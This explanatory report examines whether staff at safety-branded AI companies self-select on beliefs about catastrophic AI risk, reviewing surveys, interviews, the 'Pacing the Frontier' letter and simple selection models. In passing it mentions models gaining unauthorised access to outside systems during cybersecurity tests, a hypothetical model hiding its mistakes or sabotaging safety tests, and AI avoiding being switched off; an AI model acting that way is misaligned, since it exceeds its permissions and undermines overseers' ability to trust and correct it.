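# Self-selection and mission commitment among staff of safety-focused AI companies

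## The two questions and the terms they need

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. Some of their employees believe that AI could kill everyone, and say so publicly while continuing to build it.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of whether AI systems have the aims their developers intended. Hubinger, who was still on Anthropic's staff when he replied, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning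 superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and many readers had never seen such numbers before. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* included a comparison with Boeing, in which the company's head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison fairly shows how little risk people accept from a plane, but it leaves out why AI staff stay. By Coxon's account, researchers inside the AI companies see the hazards clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Boeing's engineers do not usually think that a more careless firm would fly the same passengers if Boeing stopped. The researchers' reasoning is a form of the counterfactual argument, which is that someone less careful would do the work if this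 company or this person did not.

How far outsiders should trust what staff at safety-focused AI companies say about danger depends on two questions. The first is whether these companies attract people who already rated catastrophic risk higher or lower than other experts do. The second is whether believing that their employer makes the world safer makes staff too optimistic about its models. One proposed mechanism for this optimism is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's conduct, which people may relieve by changing a belief.

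Both questions matter wherever a risk report or forecast uses staff estimates. The people who know a company's models best usually work there, so outsiders can hardly do without their judgment. Suppose a risk report relies partly on the opinion of forty employees that a model is unlikely to sabotage its own safety tests. If all forty joined the company because of the same argument, their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of forty strangers. If working there has made them too lenient towards its models, their estimate of the risk is too low, and polling another forty colleagues won't correct it. A reader who doesn't know whether either is true can't tell whether to adjust the estimate, or in which direction.

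Official company documents are a poor substitute for asking the staff. In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, considered these the wildest risk factors in the history of such filings. After reading the document closely, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought instead that the company was playing the danger down quite a lot in order to sound normal. A prospectus has to warn investors and protect the seller from lawsuits, so on either reading it is weak evidence of what any particular employee believes.

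### What safety-branded companies say they are doing

A safety-branded company is a frontier AI company that says it lowers the risk from AI by taking part in the race. The term refers only to this claim, not to how safe the company's models are. The German broadcaster DW reports that some experts suspect that the cautious public stance of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is partly marketing. DW also reports that OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose defining mission was responsible AI, and that this mission drew engineers away from Google.

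Anthropic came out of OpenAI. Amodei left in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed, according to the investment researchers at Contrary Research. Trade-press accounts such as Built In's *Anthropic* attribute the split to concern about OpenAI's commitment to safety, while Amodei describes a group who trusted each other and believed that models would keep getting better as they got bigger, but that size alone would not give them good values.

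Anthropic's fullest short statement of its strategy is near the start of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document it uses to shape its Claude models. Askell and colleagues concede that Anthropic is in a "peculiar position", since it builds a technology that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. They call this "a calculated bet" and argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This is the counterfactual argument applied to a company, and it depends heavily on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless.

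Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons for studying frontier models rather than smaller ones, which a university laboratory could study at no risk to anyone. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how methods and dangers change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, the company expects that only work on large models can produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic also acknowledges that safety research may speed up the arrival of the dangerous AI it is meant to guard against.

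The rest of the strategy concerns influence. Askell and colleagues write that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company a greater say in policy and industry norms. On its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic promises to set the industry's bar for safety and to start a "race to the top" in which developers have to compete on safety. It also spends money on public policy. In July Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a non-partisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which brought the total to $40 million. Anthropic uses the same language about unprecedented risk and the race to the top to attract job applicants on its recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*.

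In September, Amodei (2026) still described Anthropic's course in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as a "middle way" between abstaining and recklessness, but he now held that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers must also improve their models more slowly. But Mills reports that in its prospectus the following month, Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. It also said that their capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

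Anthropic's 2023 statement set out what the company would do depending on how hard safety turned out to be, which it did not claim to know. If safety proved close to impossible, Anthropic would gather evidence that safety techniques fail and sound the alarm, but it warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. The strategy therefore works in the worst case only if staff can recognise bad news about their own models, and undue optimism would weaken that ability.

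### Three beliefs about risk

Public argument about AI staff tends to run three different beliefs together.

World risk is a person's probability that AI built by anyone causes a global catastrophe. When the catastrophe is extinction or permanent loss of control, people often call this number p(doom). Own-model risk is a person's probability that their own employer's models cause serious harm. Company difference is how much a person believes the company's existence lowers or raises world risk:

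company difference = world risk as things are − world risk if the company did not exist

A negative number means that the person thinks the company makes the world safer.

Maya, an invented example, is an engineer at a safety-branded company. She puts world risk over the next twenty years at 20%. She puts own-model risk at 1% for the models her company will release in the coming year. Her company difference is minus 2 points, so she believes world risk would be 22% without her employer. These estimates are consistent because she thinks most of the danger comes from other developers and from systems nobody has built yet, and that her company slightly reduces the total.

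Each of her numbers can change while the other two stay where they are:

| What happens | World risk | Own-model risk | Company difference | Implied world risk without the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 1% | −2 points | 22% |
| Governments give up talks on limiting AI | 30% | 1% | −2 points | 32% |
| A test shows that her company's new model hides its mistakes | 20% | 4% | −2 points | 22% |
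| She decides that her company is making its rivals hurry | 20% | 1% | +1 point | 19% |

The failed test doesn't change her estimate of world risk because "serious harm" is a lower bar than global catastrophe. A model that hides its mistakes could ruin a hospital's records without threatening humanity. If the flaw looked likely to carry over into much stronger models, she should raise her estimate of world risk too. In the last row, she has changed her mind about her employer's share in the danger to the world without learning anything new about how great that danger is.

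It would be wrong to quote Maya's 20% as her opinion of her company's product, or her 1% as evidence that insiders find AI safe. Real statements can be misread in the same way. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a world risk, for extinction within ten years, and his post gave no figure for the models that Anthropic sells today. One person's reported world risk can also vary with the wording. Nolan gives Amodei's range as 10% to 25% for AI destroying humanity, whereas Axios reports that Amodei put 25% on things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction.

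Company difference makes sense only to someone who thinks that developers' choices matter, because if the risk of disaster were fixed, every company's difference would be zero. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He holds that the size of the risk depends heavily on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

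Joe Carlsmith, a lead author on Claude's constitution, set out all three beliefs in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an essay he wrote before starting at the company. He put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He saw a "serious chance" that Anthropic would cause, or play an important part in, the extinction or disempowerment of humanity. He still judged the company net positive for the world in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. His second belief is much more pessimistic than Maya's 1%, largely because he had future systems in mind and she was thinking of next year's releases. "Net positive" is somewhat broader than company difference because it covers all the company's good and bad effects, not only its effect on the chance of catastrophe.

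Carlsmith also shows why company difference is the hardest of the three to estimate. He feels worse when he pictures the AI industry without Anthropic, but he warns that the picture has to include what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead, which nobody can observe. They might be working at non-profits or in government, or they might be strengthening a competitor. His own decision did not depend on the answer, because he thought a person could do good inside a company that does harm overall, as long as that person's own work had a good effect. An employee's reason for staying may therefore not depend on any view about company difference.

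### Selection effects and effects of joining

Suppose a pollster finds that staff at a safety-branded company hold different views from other AI researchers. The gap could have arisen in two ways.

A selection effect is a gap between staff and outsiders that existed before the staff joined, or that arises from who stays, without anyone having to change their mind. Suppose half the researchers in a field put world risk at 5% and half at 25%, for an average of 15%. If the more worried half are three times as likely to take a job at the company, they will make up three-quarters of its staff, and the staff average will be 20%. The average can also shift slightly when someone like Coxon leaves, even though the remaining staff hold the same views as before.

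Anthropic's founding is a nearly pure case of selection, because the company could not have given its founders beliefs they already held. In Amodei's account, the founders already agreed with one another and then started a company around that agreement. Anthropic's 2023 statement traces the founding team's expectation of rapid AI progress to research that several of them did in 2019, before the company existed, and to their work on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model.

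An effect of joining is a change in a person's views caused by working at the company. An engineer may learn from test results that outsiders never see. People also absorb their colleagues' opinions, and a salary, shares, or the wish to think well of their own work can give them a motive to change their minds. Carlsmith worried about this before he started at Anthropic. He called people "quite epistemically permeable" and planned to stay in touch with people of other views. But he refused to promise that what he learned there would not move him closer to his new colleagues' views, since he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions in advance.

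In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking shares, since someone who helps judge a model's safety shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the verdict is bad. An Anthropic employee who holds shares replied that they hardly ever noticed the money influencing them, and that social and professional surroundings distort beliefs far more. Another reader answered that people are unaware of much that influences them. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to anyone who feels sure they have resisted their colleagues' influence.

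The two effects can cancel each other out. In the earlier example, the company's recruits average 20% in a field that averages 15%. If a few years of work there lower everyone's estimate by 5 points, the staff average falls to 15%, and a single poll comparing staff with outsiders will find no gap, even though both effects are large.

Neither effect by itself shows that an estimate is wrong. People who have studied a danger for years may seek jobs where they can work on it, and they may be right about the danger. Self-selection explains why the staff agree without settling whether they are right. Changes of mind after joining are also inconclusive. One employee may lower her estimate of own-model risk because she has read unpublished test results, while another lowers his because he would otherwise have to think badly of his own job. Only the first has learned something about the risk, but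 a questionnaire would record the same answer from both.

Showing that an estimate is mistaken requires evidence about the models or a record of past predictions. No such record can exist for world risk, because nobody would survive extinction to check the predictions. Own-model risk is easier to check, at least for harms that are small and frequent enough to count. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An employee who had written down the probability of such an event beforehand would now have one forecast to compare with what happened.

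## What AI company staff say about catastrophic risk

Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks a representative sample of frontier AI company staff how likely they think a global catastrophe from AI is. The best direct evidence is a small set of interviews. Several large surveys cover AI researchers in general, but company staff are a minority in them and the published results rarely show their answers separately. Other evidence includes an open letter with more than a thousand signatures and the estimates that a handful of people have given publicly.

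### What company researchers and academics expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closest to comparing company staff with outsiders. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with the 25 researchers who agreed to take part, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at a frontier company, defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and four had left one. Nine were academics, and the other five worked at non-profits or elsewhere in industry.

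The interviews covered the automation of AI research, not catastrophe in general. Participants heard an "intelligence explosion" defined as AI developing successively better AI until the process no longer needs people. Most of the researchers from frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing methods. The academics were more divided, and several expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can predict which ideas will do so.

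Affiliation did not determine everyone's opinion. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A scientist at a frontier company disliked treating automation as all-or-nothing and thought it was already happening gradually. Another company scientist suspected that the automation of AI research might not be a major event, and worried that a ban fixed in advance would do harm. The four former company researchers had mixed views about how automation would unfold. One of them feared that the first organisation to automate its research would gain permanent control over the future of AI.

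Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and those who showed little concern were mostly academics. The interviewers had asked how worried people were "compared to other AI risks", so someone who thinks every risk from AI is tiny could still rank this one first. The interviewers did not ask for a probability of catastrophe, so the answers don't show whether company researchers would have given a higher one than academics.

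The groups also differed in how freely they could talk. All the frontier company researchers regularly discussed these scenarios at work, and one was impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves. One PhD student said that anyone who brings up such things in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said scepticism is part of academic culture, where people take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. Academics who don't mention catastrophe may therefore still have some concern about it, and company researchers may talk about it fluently partly because they have had practice.

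Participants explained the divide in different ways. Some company staff pointed to selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia to join. A former company scientist thought experience mattered more, because staff had watched arguments that a slowdown was imminent fail year after year. Sceptics said the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. All three explanations could be true, and 25 conversations held at one point in time aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

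In context, "deep believers" describes people who believe that AI will become extremely powerful, perhaps soon. They may expect it to kill everyone or to cure cancer, or they may think both are plausible. Selection for belief in powerful AI is therefore different from selection for belief that catastrophe is likely, although the first could lead to the second.

Seven people are a small sample of thousands of employees. Even if seven randomly chosen employees all held the same view, the 95% confidence interval for the share of their colleagues who agreed would extend down to 59%. Field and colleagues also recruited non-randomly, finding fifteen participants through papers and conference workshops on related subjects, and the other ten through recommendations and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The academics they reached had probably thought more about self-improving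 AI than most academics have, which would make the gap between academics and company staff look smaller than it is. Company scientists willing to give an hour to safety researchers may be more worried than their colleagues, which would make the gap look larger. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and an AI system, Claude, sorted participants into the categories used in the comparisons by employer.

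A larger study found no such divide. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a monthly panel of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. After the first three rounds, it compared every pair of expert groups on each question where a higher answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The Institute concluded that the groups largely expected the same future, and noted that this fits poorly with the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster gains than other people do.

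The panel's membership doesn't fully support that conclusion. Only 20 of its 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip maker Nvidia. The group's median mostly reflects the other 56, and might barely change even if the 20 held quite different views. The result is good evidence against a broad split between industry and everyone else, but it is only weak evidence of what frontier company staff think.

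The Institute did find one large gap between its panel and the heads of the frontier companies, who had publicly predicted much faster progress. On at least one question, progress has since been faster than most of the panel expected. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030, but Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026. Company staff's belief in fast progress may therefore be a better forecast rather than a peculiarity of the group.

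### From faster progress to higher risk

A later round of the same panel shows how expectations about speed turn into expectations about danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panel members estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They answered in May and June 2026, once for a world where AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and once for a world where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert answers were:

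| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two people who agree on how dangerous each kind of future would be, as given in the right-hand column, can still reach different estimates of world risk by 2100 if they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. If we leave out the futures between slow and rapid for simplicity, an academic who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely should put the risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. A company engineer who thinks it is 80% likely should put it at 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%, more than twice as high.

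If frontier company staff report higher risk to the world than academics do, part of the gap may come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. That part can be checked, because forecasts of AI progress prove right or wrong within a few years. The published medians pool all the experts, so they do not show whether the panel's company staff differ from the rest on risk or the speed of progress.

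The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of people. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which a panel answers in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's views between rounds. They judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes over the next five years. The forecasting panel's median for roughly the same period was 1%, even if progress was rapid. Differences in membership can hardly explain a gap this large. "Catastrophic" almost certainly covered much smaller disasters in the MIT study than the forecasting panel's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity. Comparing an Anthropic employee's answer to one question with a professor's answer to the other would therefore show a large gap even if the two agreed about the risk.

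### What worries AI researchers most

The largest recent survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), did not use probabilities. The team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024. Of these, 7,595 started the questionnaire (the reported response rate of 7.6%), and the team analysed 4,260 completed responses. The survey ran in June and July 2024, well before the paper was published.

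Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Existential risk, meaning an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, accounted for 3.4%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this proportion was about the same among academics and people in industry.

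This does not show that frontier company staff worry no more than professors do. "Industry" in the survey means any firm whose employees write AI papers, including banks, carmakers and small start-ups. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, which leaves about 980 people in industry and government combined. If 50 of them worked at frontier companies and 15% of those 50 named existential risk, five times the usual rate, the share among all 980 would rise from 3% to 3.6%, too small a change to notice. The team also could not reach engineers who help train frontier models but publish nothing.

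Respondents in firms were more likely than the rest to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Treating "industry" as a stand-in for the frontier companies would suggest that their staff are unusually relaxed. Field and colleagues' interviews suggest the opposite, since the people with little concern were mainly academics.

The 3.4% figure is a poor measure of how likely the respondents thought a catastrophe was. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 10% but regarded large-scale fraud and propaganda as certain could reasonably name fraud and propaganda as the main worry. The team also counted several related worries separately: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer could fall into up to three categories, so the figures overlap, and all five together cover at most 12% of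 answers. That upper limit is more than three times the number that Karanam and the paper's summary emphasise.

About half the survey's respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is inevitable. The questionnaire did not define AGI, but the term generally means AI that can do most of what humans can. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the others. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. If the companies attract people who think AGI is inevitable, they may be recruiting from a group that is both more worried about the technology and more eager to build it. The link is weak, because 95% of that group still named something else, and the survey does not show that the people worried about existential risk or alignment are the same people who want rapid development.

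*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports an earlier survey of AI experts, in which 111 of the 1,090 people contacted replied, about 10%. Of those who replied, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas of this kind.

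Field takes this as a sign that people are less concerned because they don't know the safety arguments. It could equally be that people who already worry read the arguments, while people who find the subject silly never do. If learning the arguments creates worry, joining a company where managers discuss them openly should make people more worried. If worry comes first, any gap in concern between company staff and other people would be a selection effect. Field surveyed each person only once, so cannot tell which explanation is right. Respondents who agree that researchers "should be concerned" could also hold almost any estimate of the probability of catastrophe, since a 1% chance would concern most people.

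### Estimates of the chance of extinction

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace and colleagues worded the extinction question in several ways. In one version, they asked how likely respondents thought it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

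The mean was three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The survey would have produced this mean and median if, for example, four in five respondents had said 5% and the rest had said 61%. A company that recruited from the more worried people in the field could therefore, through selection alone, have staff whose risk estimates were several times the median.

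Self-selection by interest can strongly affect what a group believes. The same 2026 paper reports a survey of the audience at a public event on AI and existential risk at Harvard. Before anyone spoke, the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and its median fell in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the researchers' median. Selection doesn't explain the whole difference, because the wording had changed slightly, respondents chose from bands instead of writing a number, and more than two years of rapid progress separated the two surveys. Selection could be stronger among staff at frontier companies, who commit years rather than an evening, though people also take those jobs for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as pay.

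An older survey has the same problem. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote to 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. These people had chosen their careers because of the danger, so even a breakdown of their answers by employer would only compare groups of safety researchers. It would give little evidence of what the engineers, salespeople and managers who make up most of a company think.

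O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey's approach. They point out that an organisation focused on existential risk designed it, and argue that it treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They also argue that asking for probabilities conceals how uncertain and varied the opinions are. The objection about privileged access is sound, because researchers who can train neural networks have not shown that they can forecast existential catastrophe. Their claim that probabilities conceal variety is less convincing, because the gap between 5% and 16.2% shows a good deal of it. Finding out whether company staff differ from other experts would require asking both groups the same question, preferably about probability rather than each person's greatest worry.

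The studies disagree about how certain insiders are. O'Donovan and colleagues start from a finding in the sociology of technology, which they trace to Donald MacKenzie, that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. They think their own results fit this pattern. Field and colleagues' interviews do not fit it well, because the people closest to frontier AI were the ones who most often saw a clear path ahead. The UCL survey can't settle the disagreement because it does not single out the researchers closest to the technology.

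Some surveys ask about policy instead. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten of the UCL respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions in the two surveys are too different to show whether concern rose over the two years, and a majority among AI researchers in general does not show what frontier company staff want. Support for a slowdown also does not measure how much risk to the world a person expects, because someone with a very high estimate might oppose a slowdown if they expect only the careful companies to obey it.

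### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). In it they warned of "a real risk" that AI progress would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and the rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 signatories on 28 July, all employed at companies building frontier models, including some smaller ones. By the next day the total had passed 1,200, according to Fortune (2026). A copy of the list from 28 July breaks down as follows:

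| Employer | Signatures | Share of all signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The share of each workforce that signed would be more useful, but it depends heavily on which employees one counts. Google and its parent company employ well over 100,000 people, so their 191 signatures are less than 0.2% of staff, and Meta's share is around 0.1%. But most of those employees have nothing to do with frontier models, and a fair comparison would count only those who work on AI. At Anthropic and OpenAI, nearly everyone works for an AI business in some capacity. About 11% of Anthropic's staff signed if it had 5,000 employees that month, or about 15% if it had 3,500. OpenAI's 330 signatures would be 6.6% of a staff of 5,000 or 4.1% of a staff of 8,000.

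Anthropic's staff signed at a higher rate than OpenAI's unless Anthropic employed more than 1.6 times as many people, which is unlikely. So the two workforces probably behaved differently, though it is much harder to say that they held different beliefs.

The request was mild. Signers asked for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself, and Fortune describes the wording as "notably careful and slightly vague". The letter gives no probability and never mentions extinction, and its first sentence is about the dramatically better future that AI could help create. People who put the risk to the world at 0.5% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it in good conscience.

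Anthropic's chief executive and four other co-founders also signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that a security breach had led OpenAI to pause its own model training. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point to the letter's on a podcast, saying that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. With leaders taking these positions, signing was not an act of rebellion and carried little risk for employees. Some may even have felt that a missing name would look odd. Anthropic's higher signing rate could reflect more worried staff, more visible encouragement from leaders, or just a colleague who was good at circulating the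 link.

Seventy-six of the signers left comments, and their reasons varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that survival depended on slowing the race. Christian Ryan, an engineer at Anthropic, thought an American-backed effort was vital to the liberties of the free world. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted people to know that others also saw a possible need for coordination. Laura Weidinger of Google objected to a "mindless race" without assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. Only Gao's comment comes close to a statement about extinction, and he gave no numerical estimate.

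A signature is weak evidence of an employee's views on risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of a company's staff put the risk of a global catastrophe above 10%, and that 15% of them sign, compared with 10% of the others. Seeing an employee's name on the list should raise an outsider's estimate that the employee belongs to the worried half from 50% to only 60%. A missing name is even weaker evidence, because the person may have been on holiday, may distrust the US government, or may believe the danger is so great that a request for tools is an insult.

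Over a thousand employees signed the letter, including people who run the research, so concern about losing control of AI is not confined to a small fringe of the companies' safety teams. But outsiders could not sign, so the letter cannot show whether staff are more concerned than other experts.

### Established differences and individual voices

The best-established disagreement is among AI researchers in general, most of whom give extinction a low probability while a minority gives it a very high one. The surveys also support a link between taking powerful AI seriously and worrying about it, but they don't show which leads to the other.

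The gap between frontier company researchers and academics is less well established. The evidence comes from interviews with seven company researchers and nine academics, who differed on how soon and how smoothly AI will automate research. People on both sides described the divide in similar terms, which gives it some support. The larger forecasting panel found no comparable split, but it included too few frontier company staff to overturn the interview findings. No survey has established a gap in either direction on world risk itself. Nor has any established differences between current and former staff, where the interview evidence comes from four people, or between one company's staff and another's, where the best evidence is the signing rates.

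Where surveys are missing, the evidence comes from statements by individual employees. CBS News reported Evan Hubinger's estimate under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Ten per cent is twice the median in the 2023 survey but below its mean, so many researchers who have never worked at a frontier company would give a similar answer. Employees who put the risk at 1% also have little reason to contact newspapers, which have little reason to report such a low estimate.

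## How beliefs about risk decide who joins

Applicants choose employers partly based on their beliefs, and a company may prefer applicants who hold certain beliefs. Either can create a selection effect. How much staff beliefs differ from other people's, and in which direction, depends on which belief influences the choice.

### Hiring on one belief

Kovarik (2025), in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, describes the simplest case, an AI company with only two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. Under Option B, the company certainly loses a fifth of its market share. Financially, the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy, so managers who considered only money would choose Option A.

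Employees might all prefer Option B if they knew the true risk, but people's estimates of it vary. If the company hires only people who think the risk is low enough to accept, its entire staff will sincerely but mistakenly favour Option A, even if nobody deceives them.

Kovarik leaves the spread of estimates open, but a few invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that estimates among possible recruits follow a bell curve centred on the true value of 10%. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the estimates spread, is 5 points, so about two-thirds of people answer between 5% and 15%. The company hires only people whose estimate is 8% or lower. Their average follows in three steps:

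1. The cut-off lies (8 − 10) ÷ 5 = −0.4 standard deviations from the pool's average.
2. On a standard bell curve, 34.5% of people fall below that point, and the curve's height there is 0.368. Dividing the height by the share gives 1.07, the number of standard deviations by which this group's average falls short of the pool's.
3. The average estimate among the new staff is 10 − 1.07 × 5, or about 4.7%.

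The pool is right on average, yet the staff put the risk at less than half its true size. (A bell curve also contains a few impossible estimates below zero. Leaving them out raises the staff average to 5.1%.)

The new staff's estimates also vary less than the pool's, with a standard deviation of only 2.7 points. An outsider who surveyed the new staff would find that they agree fairly closely on a risk of around 5%, and could easily take that agreement for a sign of knowledge.

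The effect of this kind of selection depends on how much people in the pool disagree. If the pool's standard deviation were 2 percentage points, the same cut-off would give a staff average of about 7%. Real AI researchers disagree a great deal about the risk of extinction, so selecting on this belief could have a large effect.

Kovarik expects such filters to arise mostly without anyone planning them, because companies compete and the practices that help profits tend to survive. The company might also favour people who are shy about speaking up, which would leave private estimates accurate but make candid public ones rare. A commenter on the post added that a preference for certain beliefs could be hidden in a vague criterion such as "culture fit", but warned that a critic who finds no such preference can always propose a more hidden one. That is a good reason to want a model of selection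 whose predictions a survey could contradict.

The one-belief model also fits safety-branded companies badly. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic and puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, so high estimates don't keep everyone out of Anthropic. Another commenter pointed out that the model leaves out the belief, common among employees, that keeping their company in business lowers the total risk.

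### Joining because the company seems to help

In a more realistic model, each person in the pool has a belief about world risk and a belief about the company's benefit, which is how many points the company lowers world risk by. The benefit is company difference with the sign reversed, so Maya, who put her company difference at minus 2 points, believes the benefit is 2 points. People join if they believe the benefit is large enough.

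World risk plays no direct part in that decision. The joiners' average can still differ from the pool's if the two beliefs tend to go together:

mean world risk among joiners = pool mean + correlation × standard deviation × selection factor

The correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely high estimates of world risk go with high estimates of the benefit. The standard deviation measures how much estimates of world risk vary within the pool. The selection factor is how far the joiners' average estimate of the benefit exceeds the pool's, measured in standard deviations of that estimate. If estimates of the benefit follow a bell curve, the factor depends only on the share of the pool that joins, and it is 0.80 when the half with the higher estimates joins.

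Let the pool's mean world risk be 15%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and let half the pool join. If the correlation is +0.3, the joiners' mean is 15 + 0.3 × 10 × 0.80 = 17.4%. If it is −0.3, their mean is 15 − 0.3 × 10 × 0.80 = 12.6%. The gap grows when fewer people are willing to join:

| Share of the pool that joins | Selection factor | Joiners' mean if correlation is +0.3 | Joiners' mean if correlation is −0.3 |
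|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 0.80 | 17.4% | 12.6% |
| One in ten | 1.75 | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| One in a hundred | 2.67 | 23.0% | 7.0% |

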